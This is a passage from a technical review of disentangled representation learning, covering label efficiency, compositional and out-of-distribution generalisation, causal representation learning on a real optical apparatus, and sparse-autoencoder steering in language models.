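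This also helps explain which scores were good predictors. In Nai and colleagues' VAEs, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlated at 0.67 and 0.65 with logistic regression accuracy, compared with 0.25 for DCI disentanglement and 0.06 for MIG. In the 2024 study, DCI disentanglement's correlation with WReN accuracy at 10,000 steps was only 0.13, even though it also measures modularity, the property that van Steenkiste and colleagues had suggested made the best predictors do well.

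Logistic regression accuracy depends on both how much information a code holds and how easily a linear model can extract it. Some of the remaining disagreement is about how to define disentanglement. Vafidis and colleagues use a looser definition that requires only perpendicular directions, so a BYOL code could meet it despite a low MED score. The 2024 result counts against the stronger claim that each factor needs its own latent dimension, but it would not count against disentanglement under this looser definition.

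### Keeping 89% with 100 labels

More recent papers still use the 2019 efficiency ratio. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a network to turn random noise into an image by following a learned velocity. Their encoder describes the image with 20 tokens, each a short list of numbers, and a penalty discourages the tokens from contributing to the same parts of the velocity.

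With 100 labels on Shapes3D, boosted trees reached 89.0% of their accuracy with 10,000 labels. For the best earlier method, DyGA, the figure was 86.3%. The table compares this percentage with DCI disentanglement. MPI3D-toy is a simulated version of the robotic-arm photographs.

| Method | Shapes3D: DCI disentanglement | Shapes3D: accuracy kept | MPI3D-toy: DCI disentanglement | MPI3D-toy: accuracy kept |
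|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisDiff | 0.723 | 73.2% | 0.337 | 70.0% |
| FDAE | 0.917 | 74.6% | 0.528 | 74.5% |
| EncDiff | 0.969 | 77.2% | 0.685 | 70.1% |
| DyGA | 0.938 | 86.3% | 0.627 | 75.7% |
| Chi and colleagues | 0.977 | 89.0% | 0.710 | 75.9% |

Each percentage is relative to that method's own final accuracy, so 89.0% does not mean that the trees were right 89% of the time. A method with a lower final accuracy could have a higher percentage. All five methods aim at disentanglement, so the comparison lacks a general-purpose encoder like BYOL. On MPI3D-toy, the lead over DyGA is 0.2 percentage points, well within the reported variation.

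Methods with higher DCI scores tend to keep more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.9 on Shapes3D and 0.7 on MPI3D-toy. But five methods are too few to establish much, and EncDiff keeps less accuracy than DyGA on both datasets despite its higher DCI scores.

DyGA's training may explain this. The method, introduced in *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024), finds clusters among the values within each latent unit and moves each value slightly towards the centre of its cluster. If one unit stores object shape, cubes and spheres should then form more distinct groups, so a tree should need fewer labels to find the boundary between them. The paper credits this separation of values within a unit, which is different from separating factors across units.

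### Very few labels

The form of a code can matter a lot when labels are scarce. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) trained an encoder on 50 tasks, using data with five categorical factors and 5,400 possible combinations, and then used its code to learn a new task. A neural network given this code reached an average AUC of 0.993 on the new task with 100 examples. A network given the original scrambled input reached 0.973 with 4,400 examples.

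Both inputs contain complete information about the factors, since the scrambling is reversible. But the encoder had already learned to undo the scrambling from 10,000 examples of related tasks, while the other network had no earlier training. Comparing the code with a rotated copy would show how much of the gain came from giving each category its own units.

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) fits linear models to predict geometric properties from the codes of neural networks that model molecules and other groups of atoms. The code from a network called PaiNN gave an R² of 0.296 with 50 labelled examples, while the code from another, SchNet, gave 0.262 with 2,000. The paper calls PaiNN's code linearly disentangled, but the experiment measures how easily a linear model can read the geometry, not whether each property has its own dimension. The result therefore fits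 the informativeness explanation well.

### Learners that a rotation cannot affect

A causal test of separation would change only the axes of a code, for example by rotating it. The experimenter could then train the same kind of learner on the original and rotated codes, with the same labels and equal tuning effort.

For some learners, we can predict the result without running the experiment. Ridge regression predicts y from a code z by choosing weights w that minimise

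Σ(y − w·z)² + λ‖w‖².

Ridge regression cannot learn faster from a code that separates the factors than from a rotated code that mixes them. If a rotation R turns the separated code z into Rz, replacing the weights w with Rw leaves every prediction unchanged, because Rw·Rz = w·z, and leaves the penalty unchanged, because ‖Rw‖ = ‖w‖. Ridge regression therefore makes the same predictions from both codes for any number of training examples.

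The same is true on average for a neural network whose first layer connects to every latent dimension, if its weights start as independent Gaussian values of equal variance and it learns by plain gradient descent. This makes it less surprising that separation gave the neural networks in the puzzle experiments only a small benefit once informativeness was similar. However, popular training methods such as Adam scale each weight's update separately, so they can introduce some dependence on the axes.

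Other learners depend on the choice of axes. Suppose a code has 50 dimensions, the learner has 20 labelled examples, and the task depends on one factor. With a separated code, a lasso can look for the single useful dimension. After a typical rotation, the answer depends on all 50 dimensions, so the lasso has to estimate 50 weights from 20 examples. Rotation causes a similar problem for decision trees. The conjecture that separated factors speed up learning is therefore most plausible for sparse learners on sparse tasks, and it can fail if either is not sparse.

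### The same code before and after rotation

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, October 2026) comes close to this causal test. It starts with LeJEPA, which, like A-JEPA, predicts codes without rebuilding images. Under its assumptions, LeJEPA recovers Gaussian factors only up to a rotation. DSReg keeps the encoder fixed and looks for a rotation that separates the factors.

DSReg estimates which observed variables depend on which latent dimensions, and aims to minimise the number of these links. Suppose position affects three observed variables and colour affects three others. A separated code, with one dimension for each factor, has six links. Rotating it by 45 degrees makes each dimension affect all six variables, which gives 12 links. In practice, DSReg minimises the total strength of the links instead of their number because that is easier to optimise. It needs no factor labels, but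 it can't separate two factors that affect exactly the same variables.

Because the encoder stays fixed, Zheng and colleagues could compare the same code before and after the rotation. As expected, linear models that used the whole code recovered the factors equally well in both cases. But when modules could use only a few latent dimensions, the separated code did better on average in all six tests and in nearly every run. Three tests involved editing images, and the others involved controlling a system after seeing few transitions, predicting its next few states and detecting surprising changes. With encoders trained from pixels, the separated code did better in every run of three tests.

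This is stronger evidence than a correlation among VAEs, because the two codes contain the same information and differ only in their axes. It also supports a narrower claim, since the benefit came from limiting how many dimensions a module could use. The paper's example is a robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. A controller that can change only one latent dimension can't do this task well, however much data it has, if that dimension mixes the positions of the cup and the knife.

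All the environments were simulated or rendered, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a physical robot. The choice of task also matters. If the robot had to move the cup and knife together on a tray, a controller limited to one dimension would do better with a code that stored their shared position.

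## New combinations and changed conditions

Suppose a learner has seen red squares and blue circles but never a blue square. If its representation stores shape and colour separately, a blue square only combines two familiar values, so what the learner knows about squares and about blue things should still apply. This hoped-for benefit is different from faster learning because it concerns test images that differ from the training images.

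The encoder must map the blue square to the code (square, blue), although it was never trained on such an image. A decoder or task learner must then respond correctly to that pair of values.

### Four kinds of test

Horizontal position in dSprites runs from 0 to 31, which makes it easy to illustrate most of the tests that researchers use:

- **Interpolation:** training leaves out some values in the middle of the range, such as positions 7 and 15.
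- **Unseen combination:** every value appears in training, but some pairs don't. Squares might appear only on the left, while other shapes appear everywhere.
- **Extrapolation:** the test uses values beyond the training range, such as positions 25 to 31 after training on 0 to 24.
- **Change of domain:** the images come from a different source, such as a real robot's camera after training in simulation.

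It also matters which part of the system was trained on the new condition. Suppose an encoder trains on cubes of eight colours, and a task learner then trains on its codes for red cubes only. A blue cube is new to the task learner but not to the encoder, so the test measures whether a good code helps a learner generalise. If the encoder wasn't trained on blue cubes either, it may not produce a good code for them. A high disentanglement score doesn't rule this out, because researchers usually compute it on the kinds of image the encoder was trained on.

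### Squares on the right

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs to reconstruct images from dSprites and Shapes3D. They left some images out of the training data for both the encoders and the decoders.

The easiest dSprites test divided the values of each of the five factors into three groups, giving 243 combinations, and left one combination out of the training data (small ellipses near the bottom right, at certain angles). A harder test left out every square in the right half of the image, and the hardest left out every shape in that half.

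All the models could rebuild the single missing combination, but none could rebuild squares on the right or extrapolate. The degree of disentanglement affected only the kind of mistake they made. Models with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while models with more separated codes drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

None of these encoders separated the factors perfectly, so Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values. The decoder's average error was lower, but it still couldn't draw the missing combinations, so the encoder was not the only problem.

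Rebuilding an image may also do little to make a model learn how factors combine. A further experiment therefore gave the model two dSprites images and an instruction such as "use the shape from the second", and the model had to draw the result. The errors below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| Left out of training | Disentanglement | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
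| One combination | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| A range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| A range of values | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The models learned fairly well-separated codes, but their test error was about seven times their training error for a range of combinations and about 600 times for a range of values.

### Errors in the code itself

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) argues that evaluating reconstructed images tests the decoder as well as the encoder, and that pixel error is a poor measure of image quality. It proposes classifying new combinations of factors from the code instead, and reports that more disentangled codes tended to do better.

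*Lost in Latent Space*, a 2022 sequel by Montero, Bowers and colleagues, had already examined the codes directly. Its models typically had disentanglement scores above 0.95. The training data left out squares on the right in dSprites, blue and purple pill shapes in Shapes3D, and cylinders in half the vertical positions in MPI3D. The encoders gave these combinations the wrong codes, usually shifted towards combinations from training. The shifts were smaller in MPI3D.

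To test whether the decoder was causing the errors, Montero and colleagues trained encoders to output the true factor values directly. The same errors appeared, as they did when the researchers trained a full model on all the images, froze its decoder and retrained only the encoder on the incomplete set.

The models succeeded with some missing combinations, such as certain floor colours with certain wall colours, or a cylinder with a salmon background. The two factors in these combinations affect different pixels, so a network can read the floor colour from the floor and the wall colour from the wall. But shape and position affect the same pixels. Whether a pixel near the corner of a square is white depends on both where the object is and whether it is a square or an ellipse, so the network has to learn how the two factors combine to determine the image.

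This explanation fits most of the results, but overlap doesn't always cause failure. Träuble and colleagues trained models on correlated images, and those models could still handle unseen combinations of object size and viewing angle, even though both factors change the object's pixels.

*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested Slot Attention, a network that divides an image into slots, ideally one for each object. The training images left out half of the colours for the pill shape in Shapes3D, or half of the rotations of the heart in dSprites. Slot Attention could handle new rotations when they left a shape's local features unchanged. Its slots don't encode each property as a separate number, so the usual kind of disentanglement can't explain these successes.

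### Values outside the training range

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) compares 17 approaches across more than 2,000 trained models. The datasets were dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D and a new set of 216,000 computer-generated faces that vary in age, smile and hair colour. Four approaches, including β-VAE and Ada-GVAE, first learned a code meant to separate the factors, and a small neural network then predicted the factor values from that code. The others trained larger networks to predict the factors directly from images, in some cases after training on ordinary photographs.

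Training used only about 30% of each dataset. The encoders had not seen the held-out values or combinations, so the tests covered every step from image to prediction.

Predictions became much less accurate on held-out images, especially in MPI3D. Shapes3D was an exception, where models had some success with interpolation and unseen combinations, perhaps because its floor, wall and object always occupy roughly the same places. Results on the simulated version of MPI3D were similar, so real camera images don't explain the large drop.

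When only one factor had a new value, models still predicted the other factors fairly well. For the new value itself, they tended to guess something closer to the training average. Schott and colleagues measured this with

r = |predicted value − mean| / |true value − mean|.

If training covers positions 0 to 24 equally, the mean position is 12. A model that places an object at 22 when it is at 31 has r = (22 − 12)/(31 − 12) = 10/19, or about 0.53. Most values of r were between 0 and 1.

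Among the four approaches that aimed to separate factors, higher DCI disentanglement went with higher accuracy (correlation 0.63). However, these approaches generalised worse overall than the networks trained directly on labels.

### A perfect code can be enough, or not

Schott and colleagues also gave the small prediction network an artificial code that matched the true factors except in order and sign. The network generalised almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.99. This seems to conflict with the 2021 experiment, in which a decoder given the true factors failed.

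A network that predicts x from (x, y, c) only has to copy one number, while a network that draws a square in a new place has to combine shape and position to compute the pixels. The encoder is therefore the main obstacle to predicting factors, but the decoder can fail to draw the right image even with a perfect code.

The encoder's problem is closely related to the decoder's, because it has to infer the factors from pixels that they produced together. Separating the factors on training images doesn't guarantee that it can separate them in every combination. But a task learner that needs only one or two factors may not need to combine them in a complicated way, so a separated code may still be useful for simpler tasks even when the decoder fails to draw some combinations.

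### One network or several

Some disagreements between studies come from how much training left out. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, describe the difficulty with a number c. Take three factors, shape, colour and size, and a small blue square as the test image:

- At c = 2, training leaves out small blue squares but includes small blue circles, small red squares and large blue squares.
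- At c = 1, training leaves out every image that has two of the three properties. The test image now shares only one property with any training image.
- At c = 0, training also leaves out the individual values, so the test becomes extrapolation.

They trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets with labels for every relevant factor. No model extrapolated properly at c = 0. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models were close to 100% accurate when c was strictly between 1 and the number of factors, but struggled at c = 1. Similar models can therefore succeed in a study that leaves out one rare combination and fail in a study that leaves out a whole range.

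Training for up to 240 times as many steps did not solve the problem, and pretrained models generally did worse than models trained from scratch. Giving each factor its own network helped much more. These designs averaged about 21 percentage points above ConvNeXt, the best of the ordinary designs, but they were four to seven times the size of a standard network. Camposampiero and colleagues then tried a smaller design that separates only the first layer and the final classifiers and adds 6% to 16% to the network's size.

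The table shows accuracy on unseen combinations, where an answer counts as correct only if every factor is right. I-RAVEN contains visual puzzles, and CLEVR contains rendered scenes of simple objects. All three designs are based on ResNet-18, a standard network.

| Dataset | One shared network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
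| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

Extra size is unlikely to explain the gains in the middle column. The task involved no drawing, and the encoders had not seen the test combinations, so the results support the view that encoders are a large part of the problem.

But using a separate network for each factor doesn't guarantee that the networks learn the factors independently. If the training images never include a square on the right, a network that predicts only shape can still learn to treat "on the right" as evidence against a square. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their designs guarantees complete independence. Even the best method in the table gets almost a quarter of the images wrong.

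### From a simulated robot to a real one

In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) provide the clearest test of whether the encoder's training data matters. Their images show a robot finger and a coloured cube, and seven factors describe the finger's joints and the cube's position, rotation and colour. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs on simulated images with eight cube colours, and collected 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot. They trained half of the models on single images and half on pairs of images that differed in one factor. Many of the models trained on pairs separated the factors almost perfectly.

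Gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks then learned to predict the factors from the codes. Dittadi and colleagues tested these predictors under two kinds of change and averaged the error over every factor except colour.

In the first kind of test, the encoder had seen all eight colours but the predictor had seen only some of them. For example, a predictor might be trained on red cubes and tested on the other seven colours. More disentangled codes led to lower errors, and the effect was strong for trees and mild for neural networks.

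A small example shows why trees benefit more. Suppose a cube is at position x, and c is 0 if the cube is red and 3 if it is blue. In the mixed code (x + c, x − c), both numbers equal x for every red cube, so a tree trained on red cubes can learn to predict position from the first number alone. If a blue cube is at x = 5, the tree then places it at x + c = 8. In the code (x, c), c is the same for every red cube, so the tree cannot split on it. Ridge regression avoids the mistake even with the mixed code, because it gives the two numbers equal weight and c cancels out.

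In the second kind of test, the encoder had not seen the new condition either. It was tested on four new cube colours or photographs of the real robot, with no further training. Disentanglement had only a small effect. For trees, it still correlated somewhat with performance on the new colours, but for the photographs any relationship was minor at best.

Adding noise to the encoder's training images helped much more. With noise, the predictors located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of the range on each axis. Noise made no difference when the encoder had already seen the test colours. The researchers trained half of the models with noise and half without it, under otherwise matching settings, so the comparison is good evidence that noise caused the improvement.

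The evidence for disentanglement is weaker because the more disentangled codes may also have been more informative, as in the studies of learning speed. Their predictions were also more accurate when conditions did not change.

### Agents in changed surroundings

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, since one bad code can lead to an action that takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar. An early method, DARLA (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017), trains a β-VAE on images, freezes the encoder, and then learns a policy from its codes. Without further training, DARLA's agents transferred better than standard agents to a changed version of the environment. However, standard agents learn to see and act at the same time, so DARLA's agents differ from them in having a frozen, pretrained encoder as well as disentangled codes, and this comparison can't show which difference helped.

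*The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on a larger scale, with 240 encoders and more than 10,000 policies trained on a simulated version of the robot finger and cube. Some tests used conditions new only to the policy, and others used conditions also new to the encoder, including the real robot. Many policies were surprisingly robust, but disentanglement only weakly predicted which ones. A better predictor was whether a simple model that predicted factors from the same code also stayed accurate when conditions changed.

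Two later methods train the encoder and the policy together. TED, from *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), adds a training task that uses the order of observations to separate factors. Policies trained with TED performed better with background colours and goal positions that were absent from training.

CMID, from *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), addresses distractors that are correlated with useful information. If a robot's colour is always paired with a property that affects how it moves, an agent may rely on the colour and fail when the pairing changes. CMID reduces only the dependence between the representation's dimensions that remains after taking other information into account, because forcing the dimensions to be independent would not suit correlated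 data. It improved performance when the correlation changed.

Both methods address the right problem, but their extra training tasks can also change what information the encoder keeps, so separation may not have caused the gains.

### Predicting several steps ahead

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check of whether disentanglement and generalisation rise together. Its agents learned from recordings of 20 related tasks, such as running at different speeds with bodies of different lengths. The agents were not told which task they faced, so an encoder summarised their recent experience in ten numbers. The method trains this encoder to help predict the agent's states, in encoded form, several steps ahead, and adds a contrastive objective that makes different tasks easier to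 tell apart. The inputs were measurements of the robot's state, not images.

Ten of the test tasks used factor values that the encoder had not seen, either between the trained values or outside the training ranges. Unseen values between the trained ones had little effect on performance. In a task about spinning an object at different speeds, the average return was 943 on tasks from the training range and 948 on tasks with unseen values. Values outside the training ranges were harder. When a four-legged robot had to run in new directions, the return fell from 756 to 411.

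The new method had the highest average return on changed tasks in eight of nine environments, although some of the leads were very small. Nakhaei and colleagues also report disentanglement scores for three environments, and the table compares their method with two others in two of these. CSRO is an earlier contrastive method, and autoregression predicts the original measurements several steps ahead instead of their coded form.

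| Method | Finger: DCI disentanglement | Finger: return on changed tasks | Walker: DCI disentanglement | Walker: return on changed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO | 0.36 | 763 | 0.42 | 612 |
| Autoregression | 0.23 | 846 | 0.30 | 706 |
| New method | 0.46 | 887 | 0.40 | 788 |

In Walker, the new method's return was 29% higher than CSRO's, although their codes were about equally disentangled. Autoregression beat CSRO in both Walker and Finger, even though its code was less disentangled. Across all six methods, the rank correlation between disentanglement and return on changed tasks was 0.6 in the third environment, Cheetah, but 0.2 in Finger and −0.1 in Walker. Six methods are too few for precise estimates, but a strong and general effect should have produced more consistent correlations.

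Informativeness doesn't explain the returns either, since autoregression came second in Walker with one of the least informative codes. In all three environments, the two best methods learned to predict several steps ahead. Such prediction is therefore a more likely cause of the gains than disentanglement, but it can't be the whole explanation, because autoregression did poorly in some of the other environments.

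## Tests on physical systems and inside language models

Programs generated most of the images in the earlier experiments from a list of factors, so the images had the structure that the models were meant to recover. Physical equipment and trained language models are harder tests because nobody designed their output to separate neatly into factors. To check the results, researchers have used equipment with known settings and text with known properties.

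### Five settings and a camera

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used an optical experiment to test three methods of causal representation learning, which tries to recover factors that may influence one another. The apparatus is a long box with a light source at one end and a camera behind two rotating polarisers (filters that pass light vibrating in one direction). The researchers set five controls: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, and the polarisers' angles θ₁ and θ₂. They therefore know the true factors behind every image.

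The physics is simple. Each colour's brightness in the image rises roughly in line with its setting until the centre of the picture is overexposed. The polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀,

where β₀ allows for the light that leaks through when the polarisers are crossed. Turning both polarisers by the same amount leaves this factor unchanged. The separate angles show up only in reflections that form a halo around the edge of the image. All five settings are nevertheless recoverable, because an ordinary network trained with labels predicted them reliably from new images.

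Gamella and colleagues chose the settings by computer to fit each method's assumptions about how factors vary, so the study tests only the step from settings to images. To help explain any failures, they built a simulator that produces similar images and sensor readings without noise. If a method works on the simulated data but not the real data, it probably fails because of something the simulator leaves out.

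The first method, which Simon Buchholz and others published in 2023, compares recordings made under different interventions. It received 10,000 images from normal operation and 10,000 from each of five interventions that each shifted the average value of one setting. Its mean correlation with the true settings was 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise. The lights flicker 2,000 times a second, and the polarisers change how strongly the flicker and the sensor noise affect the image, so the noise isn't simply added to a clean picture.

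The second method looks for what two sets of measurements have in common. The images and the light sensors share the three colours, and the method recovered these as a group. The images and each angle sensor share one polariser angle, which the method failed to recover even though the sensor's reading is almost exactly that angle. The part of the model that processed the sensor reading passed the angle on correctly, but the image encoder didn't extract it, although the same encoder could when trained with labels. Results were about as poor on simulated images, so noise was not the main problem.

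CITRIS, the third method, learns from a sequence of 100,000 observations and a record of which setting the experimenters changed at each step. Its average R² for matched factors was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, while the largest mismatched value was above 0.6 in both. The original CITRIS study used true factor values to choose among versions of the model during training. Gamella and colleagues skipped this step because a real user wouldn't have those values, and their checks during training did not suggest that this hurt the result.

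Two of the three methods therefore failed even without real-world noise. Gamella and colleagues searched over training settings, reproduced results from the original papers and asked the methods' authors for help, but a different network or more data might still have worked. The results weaken the claim that current methods can find the factors, but not the claim that separable factors exist, since the box has five separate controls and a supervised network could recover all of them.

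The published reply so far is a correction that Gamella and colleagues made after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the second method. They clarified that different settings always produce different images and fixed an incorrect statement about one of their scores, but they did not withdraw the main conclusion.

### Later attempts

Researchers have since used the optical data for other purposes. *CIDER-FM* (2026), for example, estimates how changing the red light affects a sensor, but it receives the variables as numbers rather than having to find them in images.

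*CausalVerse* (2025) is a large set of realistic simulated images and videos, which *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) used to compare training objectives. In one comparison, a contrastive objective reached an R² of 0.92 but a matched correlation of 0.36, and in another the figures were 0.94 and 0.62. Both representations therefore resemble the rotated code, in that they are highly informative about the factors but separate them poorly.

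Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, respond to the gap between theory and practice by aiming to recover factors in blocks instead of individually. Most guarantees need interventions that change one factor at a time. If the only available interventions change both polariser angles together, in several different ways, the theorem allows a learner to recover the two angles as a block, with no colour information mixed in, but not to separate them from each other. The theorem requires that nothing outside the block influences the factors inside it, and that the interventions' effects vary enough to cover every direction within the block. In tests on video of a simulated robot, the method kept much of the information about the block, although the data violated several of the theorem's assumptions.

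### From drawn shapes to plankton

The real images in the microscopy study by Dapueto and colleagues had no recorded factors, so the researchers judged separation by rescoring the fine-tuned models on synthetic shapes and by comparing some dimensions with measurements of the organisms. The models were Ada-GVAEs, which learn from pairs of images. A large network already trained on ordinary photographs first turned each image into 768 numbers, and the Ada-GVAE compressed these to ten. The table gives OMES scores for this method and for one that starts from pixels. Both scored about 55 before fine-tuning. The last two columns give a small neural network's accuracy at naming the type of organism or cell.

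| Microscope images | OMES, from pixels | OMES, from 768 features | Accuracy, ten-number code | Accuracy, all 768 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton, lensless microscope | 39.1 | 52.5 | 94.6% | 99.5% |
| Plankton, WHOI collection | 47.0 | 51.1 | 63.2% | 97.2% |
| Yeast vacuoles | 48.5 | 54.1 | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Human cells | 31.2 | 51.0 | 73.0% | 95.0% |

Starting from the 768 features preserved nearly all the separation, as measured by OMES. But DCI disentanglement fell from 44 to between 33 and 41, and the models that started from pixels still scored higher on two of the four datasets.

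The ten-number codes were less accurate in every test, and the gap was much larger on the WHOI plankton. Dapueto and colleagues describe this loss as a trade-off for interpretability. But the codes also have far fewer numbers than the representations they were compared with, so compression could explain some or all of the loss. Testing a mixed code of ten numbers would have shown how much of the loss came from separating the factors.

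Identifying plankton and abnormal cells are natural tasks in the sense used here, since biologists have their own reasons to do both. On the lensless images, size and texture mattered most to the classifier, and those two dimensions were enough to distinguish four of the ten species. On the human cells, nearly all the dimensions were about equally important. An older set of hand-designed measurements reached 78.9% accuracy on those cells, against 73.0% for the learned code. The older set described the nucleus and the surrounding cytoplasm separately, while the learned code described the whole image. Texture, colour, shape and size therefore seem to be a poor set of factors for that task, even if a code separates them well.

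The separated code did help explain a mistake. Dapueto and colleagues left one plankton species, *Arcella*, out of training, and the classifier confidently labelled it as *Euplotes*. The code put the two species close together in colour and size but far apart in shape and texture, so a biologist could see how the label was wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for a better way to divide up the list.

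A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, only some of which are active at once. If h is the original list, the features f and the reconstruction ĥ are

f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the features. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, for example, turned 4,096 activations from the model Llama 2 7B into 16,384 features. Other versions enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the largest features and setting the rest to zero.

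The problem is much the same as with images. Training uses no concept labels, and researchers hope that a preference for sparse codes will produce meaningful axes. People then decide which concepts to look for when they judge the result.

### Sentences with four known properties

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this hope with 382,884 sentences they generated from grammar rules. Each sentence has a label for voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science.

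Mueller and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with linear classifiers trained on the labels. They controlled how often two properties occurred together in the training sets. In some sets, for instance, sentences about science were usually positive. In the test sentences, the properties were uncorrelated.

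The classifiers trained on labels matched the concepts best, by a wide margin. The best unsupervised method was usually the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from differences between the activations for two sentences. Autoencoders trained on a large body of ordinary text did about as well as most of those trained on the generated sentences. Most methods, including the classifiers trained on labels, got worse once the correlation between two concepts passed 0.5.

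The autoencoders scored well on the DCI-ES measures of disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but poorly on completeness. Their codes were modular but not compact, because each concept was spread over many features. Classifiers restricted to a few features improved as more were allowed, up to about ten.

### Changing one feature

High modularity suggests that changing a feature should change only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took each concept value, such as "positive", found the feature with the largest estimated effect on it, and set that feature to five times its highest value in training. They then ran the rest of the language model and used classifiers on its final layer to measure how the probability of every concept value changed.

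They define steering selectivity as

|change in log p(target)| / Σ |change in log p(other value)|,

where the sum leaves out other values of the same concept, since making a sentence more positive has to make it less negative. This ratio has no upper limit. Selectivity in the earlier work on independent control was instead a share of the total change, so a ratio of 0.30 corresponds to a share of 0.30/1.30, or 0.23.

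| Autoencoder | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SSAE | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

These averages are low. A sentiment feature with a selectivity of 0.30 changes each of the eight concept values outside sentiment, on average, by about 42% as much as it changes its target. A few features were much more selective, with the best reaching 2.74. Changing a feature usually pushed its target in the right direction, but it also affected properties that the feature carried almost no information about.

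The experiment changed only one feature at a time, although each concept was spread over about ten. It set that feature to five times the highest training value, which is far outside the normal range. It used only simple sentences, and the classifiers measured the model's final layer rather than the text the model wrote.

### Predicting a concept and changing it

Changing a sparse autoencoder feature can affect several concepts even if the feature predicts only one, because the autoencoder encodes and decodes with different weights. W₁ determines when the feature is active, and a column of W₂ determines what changing the feature adds to the activations.

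Suppose the activations are two numbers, and later layers read sentiment from the first and domain from the second. A feature f copies the first number, so it predicts sentiment and carries no information about domain. But if its column in W₂ is (1, 0.5), raising f by 2 adds 2 to the sentiment number and 1 to the domain number. Modularity scores measure only how features are read from the activations, so this feature would still get a perfect score.

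Such a column could lower the reconstruction error if positive sentences in the training data were often about science. But correlation is probably not the main cause of the results above, since selectivity was about as low when the training correlation was 0.1. Later layers may also use one direction for several purposes. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input often differ from those that control it in the output.

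The reverse can also happen. In the code (x − y, y, c), changing the first number changes only the decoded square's horizontal position, but that number does not predict x alone. Passing one test therefore doesn't guarantee passing the other. Monitoring a model for a concept requires features that predict the concept, while altering the model's behaviour requires features that change that behaviour without side effects.

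The side effects in this study were at least predictable. When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² from 0.93 to 1.00). They call such features disjoint. If the effects also grow in proportion to the size of the change, a user could cancel an unwanted effect by adjusting a second feature, much as a linear model can undo a rotation, but controlling the concept would then take more than one feature.

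### Moving Paris to Asia

RAVEL had already tested features by changing them. Its entities include 3,552 cities, with attributes such as country, continent and language. In one example, the prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", and the experimenter replaces the value of a chosen feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. If the feature stores the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

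The Cause score is how often the target attribute changes as intended, and the Iso score is how often the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average, so an edit that did nothing would score about 50%, with a Cause score of 0% and an Iso score of 100%.

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B. The scores below are for entities that the methods had not seen in training.

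| Method | How it chooses what to change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole representation | Replaces everything | 40.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features that help a classifier predict the attribute | 48.6% |
| DAS | Directions trained to change the attribute | 56.5% |
| MDAS | Directions trained to change the attribute and leave others alone | 60.1% |

The sparse autoencoder did no better than an edit with no effect. DAS and MDAS rotate the activations to find suitable directions, so they don't depend on the model's original axes, but they need examples of the intended result. For the country attribute, separation improved through the first half of the network, with the Iso score for MDAS rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

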